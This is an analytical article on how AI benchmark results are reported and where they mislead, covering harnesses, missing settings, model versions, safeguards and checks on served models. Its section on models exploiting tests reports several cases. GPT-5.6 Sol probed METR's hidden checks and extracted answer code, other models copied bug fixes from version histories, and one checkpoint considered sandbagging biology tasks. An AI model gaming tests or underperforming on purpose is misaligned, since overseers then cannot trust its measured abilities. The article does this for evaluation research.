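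Harnesses built outside the labs have raised scores further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan moves. With this harness, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the standard one. Some of that gain comes from retries, because the team reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort and kept the better result. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% for Opus 5, up from 30.16%. ARC Prize has not verified Zeng and colleagues' scores, and anyone can tune a harness to the public games.

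### Whether to report the maximum or a standard setup

OpenAI argues for reporting the best result because customers use the model with these features switched on. ChatGPT and Codex keep the model's reasoning and compact long conversations, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. A harness that removes the model's memory therefore tests it under a handicap that no customer of those products faces. The argument is stronger for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker will use whatever harness works best. Epoch also holds that testing the limits of what a model can do requires the leading products.

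ARC Prize argues for a standard setup because scores from developers and other outsiders differ in their data, prompts and much else, so they can't be compared fairly. A developer that tailors the harness to its model may also tailor it to the test, and a developer choosing among many configurations will tend to pick one that scored well by luck. ARC Prize adds that a truly general intelligence should manage with a minimal interface and choose for itself which notes to keep. The choice of setup can also change the ranking. Under the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

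A standard harness still puts models that depend on retained reasoning at a greater disadvantage than models that write good notes. But everyone can see the conditions and rerun the test, while a model's maximum score depends on how hard its developer searched for a better setup. A table that ranks models should therefore use one setup for every row, and a judgement about danger should use the best result that anyone can obtain. Since the Astra launch, ARC Prize has promised to report and label both results, which is useful because the size of the gap is also informative.

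### The settings a reported result must state

Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with a minimum set of details: the temperature and maximum answer length, plus the harness, evaluation plan and evaluation limits if the model acts as an agent. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these. Every agent test result lacked both the plan and the limits.

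Missing test settings matter most when organisations report different scores. In just over half of the cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for a model, their scores differed by more than 5%. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether effort, tools or grading caused the difference. Some of the missing details may exist in documents that the study's database didn't capture, since part of the database comes from copies of public leaderboards.

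The minimum also leaves out things that clearly matter, such as the number of attempts. ARC Prize publishes its test code, the configuration for each model and replays of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so fuller disclosure is practical. To check a reported result, an outsider needs to know:

- the exact checkpoint, the date of the test and whether safeguards were on
- the version of the benchmark and any tasks that the tester left out
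- the full text of the prompts, including any standing instructions
- the temperature and the reasoning effort
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost
- the number of attempts at each task and the rule for combining them
- the number of complete runs behind the score and its standard error
- the tools available, including web access
- the harness, its version and how it handles the model's memory
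- the grader, with its prompt if it is a model, and how it treats refusals, technical failures and solutions that break the task's rules
- how many other configurations the developer tried before choosing this one

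## When a model passes by exploiting the test

In most tests of agents, a program scores only the outcome, such as whether the repaired software passes a set of hidden checks. Sometimes a model can produce that outcome without doing the work, for instance by finding the finished solution in a folder that the testers forgot to clear. *Exploiting a test* means improving the score through flaws in the test environment or by means that the task forbids. Many testers call this cheating, but it doesn't have to involve intent to deceive.

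### Exploits and unexpected solutions

In a December 2025 definition for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, and so "subverts the validity of the measurement". They say a model can do this by getting information that gives away the solution, or by satisfying the scoring program without doing what the task asks.

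CAISI looked for both in its past tests by having AI models read the *transcripts*, the full logs of what a model wrote and did. On CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, the model succeeded through an exploit in 4.8% of the transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, another hacking benchmark, the rates were between 0.1% and 0.3% for each type of exploit. CAISI gives all these figures as lower bounds.

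If a model repairs a bug in a way the original programmers never considered, and the repair works, it has solved the task rather than exploited the test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found tasks whose tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass. A model that overlooks a requirement in one of these tasks and passes anyway gets too high a score, but it hasn't exploited the test.

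One of CAISI's examples is harder to classify. CVE-Bench gives the model a known flaw in a web application and asks it to cause a certain kind of damage. Some models ignored the flaw and crashed the server with a generic attack. CAISI's prompt had not told them to use the flaw, and a real attacker who wanted the server offline wouldn't care how it happened. But the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can turn a particular flaw into an attack, and a generic attack is weak evidence of that. CAISI classed these runs as cheating and then added a rule, described in its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, that attacks that don't use the given flaw count as failures.

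If only breaking a stated rule counted as an exploit, the same behavior would have been legitimate before CAISI changed the prompt and an exploit afterwards. Under CAISI's definition, the behavior counts the same way both times, but the definition relies on the testers' view of what the benchmark should measure, which others may not share. Stated rules can also be too strict. The old prompt forbade looking up "any additional information" about the flaw, which would have ruled out downloading the program's source code, something human researchers often do and CAISI now allows.

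The same action can be an exploit in one test and part of the task in another. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that reads a later version of the program is exploiting the test, because that version contains the answer. On ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the model receives the program's version history up to and including the repair, because the task is to turn the repaired flaw into an attack.

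### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, the day OpenAI announced the model. Its main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. Length here is the time the task takes a person, however long the model takes. The test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to the newsletter Transformer in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

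That estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks. If a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours. If counting exploits as successes raises these rates to 85% and 70%, a standard curve puts the horizon at about 58 hours, seven times as long. The curve assumes that the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. Here they fall by about 0.30 per doubling and are still 0.85 for eight-hour tasks, so the curve needs almost three more doublings to reach 50%.

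Sol exploited METR's tasks more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one case it used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden checks, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of exploits | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
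| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. The interval for the 11.3-hour estimate is wide, but not extremely wide by METR's standards. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The larger problem is that the usual rule gives Sol no credit for a task it exploited, even if it could have solved the task by permitted means.

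After discarding the exploits, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding exploits may also bias the estimate upwards, if Sol mostly used them on tasks it would otherwise have failed. Counting exploits as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do and gives an estimate well beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

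All three estimates also depend on how well METR detects exploits, because any exploit it misses counts as a success under every rule. METR added that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model exploits them, so another tester might find a different rate. METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly because of other scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgment appeared in a report that needed OpenAI's approval before publication.

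### What OpenAI published about the same model

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) came out on the same day as METR's report and announced a new record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The full launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), followed on July 9 and lists Sol at 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 72.7% on DeepSWE (a test of long programming tasks in real projects) and 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro. Neither post explains how OpenAI scored runs that exploited these tests, or whether it looked for such runs.

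OpenAI's system card for the model gives more detail on some other benchmarks. On PostTrainBench Lite, where an agent has to improve a small language model, a second model checks for invalid strategies such as training on the test data, and any run it classifies as cheating scores zero. On ExploitGym, a run counts only if a judge model confirms that the attack used the intended flaw. OpenAI used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, although its makers have since released version 2.0, which better protects the servers against unintended attacks.

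None of this shows that exploits inflated Sol's coding scores. The rate METR saw is specific to its tasks, prompts and harness, and Terminal-Bench may have offered fewer opportunities for exploits. But OpenAI also reported seeing Sol "cheating on tasks" during internal use, so the behavior was not confined to METR's test. The gap in OpenAI's account also concerns the programming scores, which are the closest to what METR was trying to measure.

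SWE-Bench Pro calls for particular caution. Artificial Analysis removed it from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that the data company Datacurve reviewed a set of runs and found that the benchmark's scoring programs had misjudged about a third of them. Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in that finding. But OpenAI's audit found similar problems. An automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249.

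Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting good solutions, and weak tests raise them by accepting bad ones. OpenAI's launch table lists Claude Fable 5 at 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, 15 points above Sol. Without the transcripts, a reader can't tell whether copied solutions account for any of that lead.

### The IQuest-Coder score

Around the start of 2026, IQuestLab reported that its open-weight programming model, IQuest-Coder-V1, had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. With only 40 billion parameters, the model appeared to beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. A developer who posts on X as Xeophon found that the model had looked up the bug fixes, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The test environment contained each project's full version history, including the later changes in which human programmers had fixed the bugs.

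The benchmark's maintainers already knew about this flaw. In an earlier discussion on the forum Hacker News, one of them called it "a classic bug" and said the team had patched it. IQuestLab had used an outdated copy of the test environment, according to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The lab reran the benchmark in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, slightly below Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and GPT-5.1 (76.3%).

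Machine Herald (2026), summarizing work by a group at Berkeley, reported that 24.4% of runs copied an answer. If that is right, and if all of those runs passed, METR's three rules would have given very different scores here too: 81.4% if copied answers count as successes, 57.0% if they count as failures, and 75.4% if they are discarded. The new run suggests that the model could fix most of these bugs without copying, so counting copied answers as failures would have understated its ability by about 19 points. When testers can close the loophole, repeating the test is better than applying any of the three rules.

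Xeophon was able to make the discovery because IQuestLab had published its transcripts. One Hacker News commenter took that openness as a sign of an honest mistake, which is probably right. Another replied, probably also correctly, that the lab evidently hadn't looked at its own output, or it would have noticed the copying immediately.

### What a reported result should say about exploits

A developer should state the benchmark's version, whether the model had web access, and what else the model could reach inside the test environment, such as a project's version history. Epoch AI, for example, explains on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that its setup deletes any version history later than the bug report and blocks network access. CAISI had been running the same benchmark with internet access while other testers ran it without. The benchmark's documentation set no clear standard, so CAISI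 discovered the difference by reading transcripts the other testers had posted.

Closing known loopholes doesn't catch new ones, so the developer should also say who or what read the transcripts, how many they read, and how many exploits they confirmed. Reading a sample by hand can easily miss an exploit that occurs in one run in 300. CAISI has several AI models read each transcript and gives them the intended solution for comparison. While developing the system, CAISI set these models to be overly suspicious and had people check what they flagged, because missing an exploit is worse than raising a false alarm. Readers have little reason to believe a report of no exploits if the developer doesn't describe such a search.

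The rule for scoring confirmed exploits matters as much as the search for them. A headline score should normally count them as failures, because a customer who asks for a bug fix has no use for a model that defeats the checks. The developer should also report the score with exploits counted as successes, so that readers can see how much the rule changes the result. In tests for dangerous capabilities, counting exploits as failures can understate what the model can do, because a model that found a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. In that case, the developer should close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks.

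A note of two or three sentences would be enough. It might say, for example, that AI reviewers read all 1,500 transcripts, that engineers confirmed 45 successful exploits and scored them as failures, and that counting them as successes would raise the score from 64% to 67%. Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders check the note. For a benchmark with secret questions, CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of the tasks and keeping the rest private.

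## Which version of the model was scored

Two testers using the same settings may still be testing different models, because developers use one product name for several versions. A score supports different claims depending on which of four versions produced it.

A *preview checkpoint* is one that the developer tests before release and may never sell. Its score can show what the developer could build by a certain date and at a certain cost, but customers may not get the same result. A *tuned variant* is a version the developer has adjusted for a particular test. Its score is good evidence about that variant on that test but weak evidence about the general-purpose model sold under the same name.

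The *released checkpoint* is the set of weights used in the product. Testing it without safeguards shows what the model itself can do, which matters for comparing models' abilities and judging how dangerous they are. The *released system* is that checkpoint plus the safeguards that screen requests and any weaker model that answers in its place. The system's score is the best guide to what a customer will get.

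### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena). Visitors to the site enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the score put Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then discovered that the version on LMArena, which Meta had optimized for conversation, was not the one people could download.

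LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). When LMArena adjusted its scores for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The released version of Maverick, the only one people could download, ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later. It was probably better than that rank suggests, because many models on the list had nearly equal scores.

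Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the name of its LMArena entry, and it told reporters that it tries out many versions of its models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to services that were still setting the model up. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena instead complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model, and that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena said it was changing its policies to prevent a repeat.

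Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models ...". Meta had acknowledged doing this for only one benchmark. Epoch AI's rerun of GPQA Diamond found no significant gap for Maverick, which suggests that the problem did not inflate every score by much.

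### Private testing of many variants

Maverick's LMArena entry was one of many versions that Meta had tried there. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected a random sample of votes from January to March 2025 to find unreleased models that were competing under code names. They traced 27 of these to Meta, which was testing them shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but found none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when they included LMArena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

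Private testing can inflate a score in the same way as reporting the best of several effort settings, because the highest score tends to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues simulated this with variants whose true scores averaged 1200. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in this simulation arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high on average. On LMArena's scale, voters prefer a model with a 14-point lead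 about 52% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same checkpoint of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling LMArena, and got scores of 1052 and 1069. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap. It is right that the scores are no evidence of a real difference, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But this supports the researchers' argument, because four other models ranked between the two entries, and a developer who kept the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

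They then submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and choosing the better variant isn't cheating if the developer then releases it. LMArena argues that its site should help developers find their best models, and that the effect of luck shrinks because visitors keep voting after the choice. If a variant gets as many votes after selection as before, the excess due to luck in its combined score falls by half. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the chosen model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

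The two sides also disagreed about who could test variants privately. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy and wrote that Cohere learned of it only after asking LMArena about something else. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time, but LMArena's planned changes included neither.

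Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply left out what he considered the most interesting point, that a developer can test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. LMArena had answered that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. That rule would limit the damage if LMArena could enforce it, but it had failed for Maverick a few weeks earlier.

Each private variant also gives its developer more prompts from LMArena's visitors, which the developer can use as training data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Even so, the experiment shows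 how tuning can greatly improve a model's results on one test without making the model better in general.

### OpenAI's o3

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a math benchmark whose questions OpenAI commissioned and owns. Most rival models scored around 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The gap between the two o3 scores is about four times its standard error, so chance can't explain it.

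Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or a different set of questions. OpenAI may have used the 180 problems in a November 2024 edition, whereas Epoch used 290 problems from February 2025. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the larger edition kept those 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the 110 new ones would score 15.5%. Epoch's figure corresponds to about 29 of the 290 problems, so the different questions can't explain the whole gap.

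Differences in computation are the best-supported explanation for the gap. A news report on BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI's December results had included a lower-bound score that matches Epoch's. It also noted that Mark Chen of OpenAI had linked the 25% to aggressive use of computation. The preview checkpoint may therefore also have scored about 10% under more ordinary settings. Epoch had offered similar explanations for a gap on o3-mini, a smaller model, and the blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's admission that "we lack full insight into their methods".

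The released o3 was also a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before the December announcement, as OpenAI later confirmed to ARC Prize. Outsiders can't tell how much the change of model, rather than the amount of computation, affected the mathematics results. They can't run the preview, and ARC Prize says every released setting of o3 uses less computation than the version it tested.

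ARC Prize's first o3 scores also came from a different version than the one OpenAI released. In December 2024, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) therefore calls the December model "o3-preview". It explains that the released model also accepts images, that OpenAI tuned it for chat and other products, and that OpenAI had trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on the benchmark's public tasks.

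The released model's score was still uncertain. At medium effort, o3 answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, still well below the preview. At high effort, it answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right, which could be mistaken for confirmation of the December score. ARC Prize left the high-effort result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be the easy ones.

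### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request for topics such as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of frontier AI models. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user. Through the API, a flagged request fails unless the customer has turned on the fallback.

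Anthropic said that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It was more common in tests, which contain more science and security questions than ordinary use does. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it in about 8% of tasks. It affected 20.9% of Anthropic's trials on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Testers had to decide how to handle these cases, and the newsletter The Batch collected several of the results in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The last column below gives Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.

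| Test | Fallback answers count (%) | Refusals count as failures (%) | Only tasks that Fable 5 answered itself (%) | Mythos 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18 | 55.56 | | 94.1 |
| Vals Index | 75.14 | 74.92 | | |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0 | | 22.8 | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3 | | | 88.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80 | | | 80.3 |

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, counting the refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. That is a drop from about 184 correct answers to 110 out of 198, so Opus 4.8 supplied about 74 of the correct answers. The higher score is what someone using Anthropic's apps would get, and the lower one is what an API customer would get without switching on the fallback.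 Neither score measures how well Fable 5's weights handle graduate-level science.

The Mythos 5 score comes closer to answering that question. It is only one point above the score with fallback, but that gap may understate the safeguards' effect on scientists. According to R&D World, Anthropic regards GPQA Diamond as saturated, meaning it can no longer separate strong models. On the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, so a biologist whose questions go to Opus 4.8 would lose about six points of accuracy.

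On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. If the two performed equally in the trials without fallback, Fable 5's success rate in the remaining fifth must have been about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's. On SWE-bench Pro, the two scores are almost the same.

Leaving out the flagged tasks measures Fable 5 alone, but it also changes the test, because the classifiers mostly flag tasks from a few fields. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by one point on the tasks it answered itself (22.8% vs. 23.8%) and by two points on the whole test (22.0% vs. 24.0%). ARC Prize has no verified Fable 5 result from that time under any rule, because it declined to run its private puzzles under Anthropic's new data retention policy.

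By September, Vals AI was publishing both counts for the next version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback answers included, and 79.03% when the 23 of 267 tasks that involved fallback counted as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so about 16 of those 23 succeeded with a fallback model.

The date of a test also matters because a developer can change its safeguards without changing the weights. At launch, one Fable 5 safeguard altered the model's abilities during a request if someone was using it to develop frontier AI. By June 11, two days after launch, Anthropic had replaced this safeguard with the fallback to an Opus model, so anyone who tested such tasks on launch day had measured a system that was no longer in use.

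### Whether only the public version matters

The Batch argues that a score for Fable 5 without its classifiers describes a model the public can't use, and that testers should measure how much capability users receive. This is right for someone choosing a product, because a security researcher gains nothing from Mythos 5's hacking scores if every request goes to Opus 4.8.

The argument fails for judgments about danger, because attackers may not stay within the limits of the product. An outside bug bounty for Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours of testing without producing a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic also judged that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards,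 for example by stealing the weights. And Anthropic lets vetted partners use Mythos 5.

Testing only the public system can also hide a model's progress. Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most of Anthropic's hacking tests when both ran without safeguards, but the two performed about the same with safeguards. An outsider who could test only the public versions might have concluded that the underlying ability had not changed.

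Testing only the strongest version can overstate the risk of a release because it leaves out the safeguards. In Anthropic's tests with the fallback switched off, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Treating it as if it were Mythos 5 would ignore that protection. To assess the risk of a release, a tester needs to measure the model without safeguards and, separately, how hard the safeguards are to defeat. For an open-weight model, the versions with and without safeguards are nearly the same, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

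Developers don't always use the strongest version of a model in their own risk tests. Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint of Mythos 5, without the usual protections against harmful requests, for its expert exercises on biological and chemical weapons and its automated tests on known biological weapons. On a small share of the biology tasks, that checkpoint considered refusing or doing worse than it could, though Anthropic thinks this did not affect its conclusions. Anthropic expected the final model's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar but did not compare the two directly. An outside tester would need access to both checkpoints to check this.

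## Proving that the served model is the one that was tested

A benchmark score describes the answers customers will get only if the company serves them the same weights, at the same precision and with the same settings, as in the test. An API customer sees only text and a model name, both supplied by the company running the servers. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves to everyone else, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

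How much an outsider can check depends on who holds the weights. Hosting companies such as Together.ai and Amazon serve other developers' open-weight models, so an outsider can download the same weights and compare them with the served model. Only the developer has the original weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

### Substitution, compression and faults

A company can charge for a large model and secretly answer some requests with a smaller one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a host that advertises Meta's Llama-3.1-405B but uses the 70-billion-parameter version. The host may do this for profit, or only to move requests off overloaded machines. Claude Fable 5 can also fall back to a weaker model, but Anthropic disclosed this.

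A host can also save money by serving a compressed version of the right model. *Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, so it needs fewer chips and often runs faster. The compressed model is nearly the same as the original, so a host may not think the change worth mentioning.

Sometimes a served model's behavior changes by accident. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* dates the first fault to August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. After a change in load balancing on August 29, the share peaked at 16% on August 31. The routing was "sticky",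 so users whose requests had gone to the wrong servers kept getting worse answers. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's, Nvidia's and Google's chips, and InfoQ (2025) reported that developers saw the episode as a sign of how hard it is to run one service on three hardware platforms.

Anthropic introduced the other two faults on August 25 and 26. A misconfiguration on Google's chips sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong token, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The last fault was in a compiler, which translates code for the chip, and it affected the step that picks the most likely next tokens. Anthropic rolled out fixes between September 2 and 18. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), it wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone". It admitted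 that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

An outside benchmark would probably have missed the routing fault too. If the 16% of requests that were misrouted succeeded 10 points less often, the average score would fall by 1.6 points, which is about as much as a GPQA Diamond score can vary by chance between runs. Because of the sticky routing, a single tester might have seen no drop or a much larger one.

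### Comparing two sets of answers

A more sensitive approach ignores whether the answers are right and asks whether they come from the same probability distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a procedure that a customer can run:

1. Choose some prompts. The researchers used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
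2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the *reference*, which is a copy of the published weights that the auditor runs, and ten from the service, with the same temperature and other settings.
3. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
4. Add the average similarity of two reference answers to the average similarity of two service answers, then subtract twice the average similarity of a reference answer and a service answer.
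5. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5%. Draw both sets of answers from the reference, calculate the result of step 4, and repeat this 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these results exceed.
6. Flag the service if its result is above the threshold.

Suppose two reference answers match at 10 of the 50 positions on average, and so do two service answers. If both sets come from the same model, a reference answer and a service answer should also match at about 10 positions, so the result should be about 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. If the two match at only 8, the result is 10 + 10 − 16 = 4. The simulation in step 5 shows whether luck could produce a 4.

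The researchers tried the test on models they had altered by compressing them or by adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The median chance of catching an altered model was 77.4%, but the test was much weaker at detecting mild compression from 32 to 16 bits. More than half the time, it caught a model given 42 steps of extra training, even when that training used computer code and the test used Wikipedia text.

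They then audited four Llama models served by nine companies in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 of the 31 combinations of company and model as different from the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false-alarm rate, they would have flagged about one or two if all 31 had matched, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A flag doesn't show why the answers differ or whether the service would score lower on a benchmark. Some of the services were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been, which could mean that the host substituted another model or configured its software badly. Cai and colleagues found that the distance can be large even for a reputable host, because companies run the same weights on different serving software.

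To check whether a closed model's service has changed since a test, an evaluator could save a few hundred answers from the API on the day of the test and compare them with later answers from the same API. Frequent checks would need a lower false-alarm rate, since a daily check at 5% would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

### What text alone misses

Cai and colleagues tested several ways of detecting a substituted model from its text output, and most failed when the substitute was a quantized version of the original. They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit version, using 10,000 training examples for each version. Accuracy was between 48.70% and 51.65%, no better than guessing. In earlier work by another group, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time.

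Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Models usually gave their family name and developer, but they correctly stated details such as their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim to be Llama also defeated the check in most cases.

Benchmark scores often weren't enough to distinguish a compressed model from the original. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. On GPQA Diamond, the original scored 29.55% and the 8-bit version 33.21%. A developer's reported scores on these tests therefore still roughly describe the compressed model. But compression lowered the smaller Llama-3-8B's score on a set of math problems from 20.43% to 15.24%, and it could also change a model's safety behavior without changing its benchmark scores.

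Model Equality Testing did worse in this study than in the original. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time and usually about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50-token answers and a temperature of 1, so the disagreement is hard to explain. An auditor should probably measure the test's power on the model being audited before treating a pass as reassuring.

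A dishonest company can make detection harder by mixing the two models. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when the service used the compressed model for 20% of its answers. If a fifth of the answers come from the substitute, the average answer moves only a fifth as far from the reference as it would under full substitution. The test squares that shift, so its result is 0.2², or 4%, of its size under full substitution, while the noise stays about the same. At the peak of Anthropic's routing fault, with 16% of requests affected, the figure would have been 2.6%.

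A company can also try to recognize audits, sending benchmark questions and repeated prompts to the tested model and everything else to a cheaper one. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, discuss a version of this called "fairwashing", in which a company gives users a biased model but shows auditors an unbiased one.

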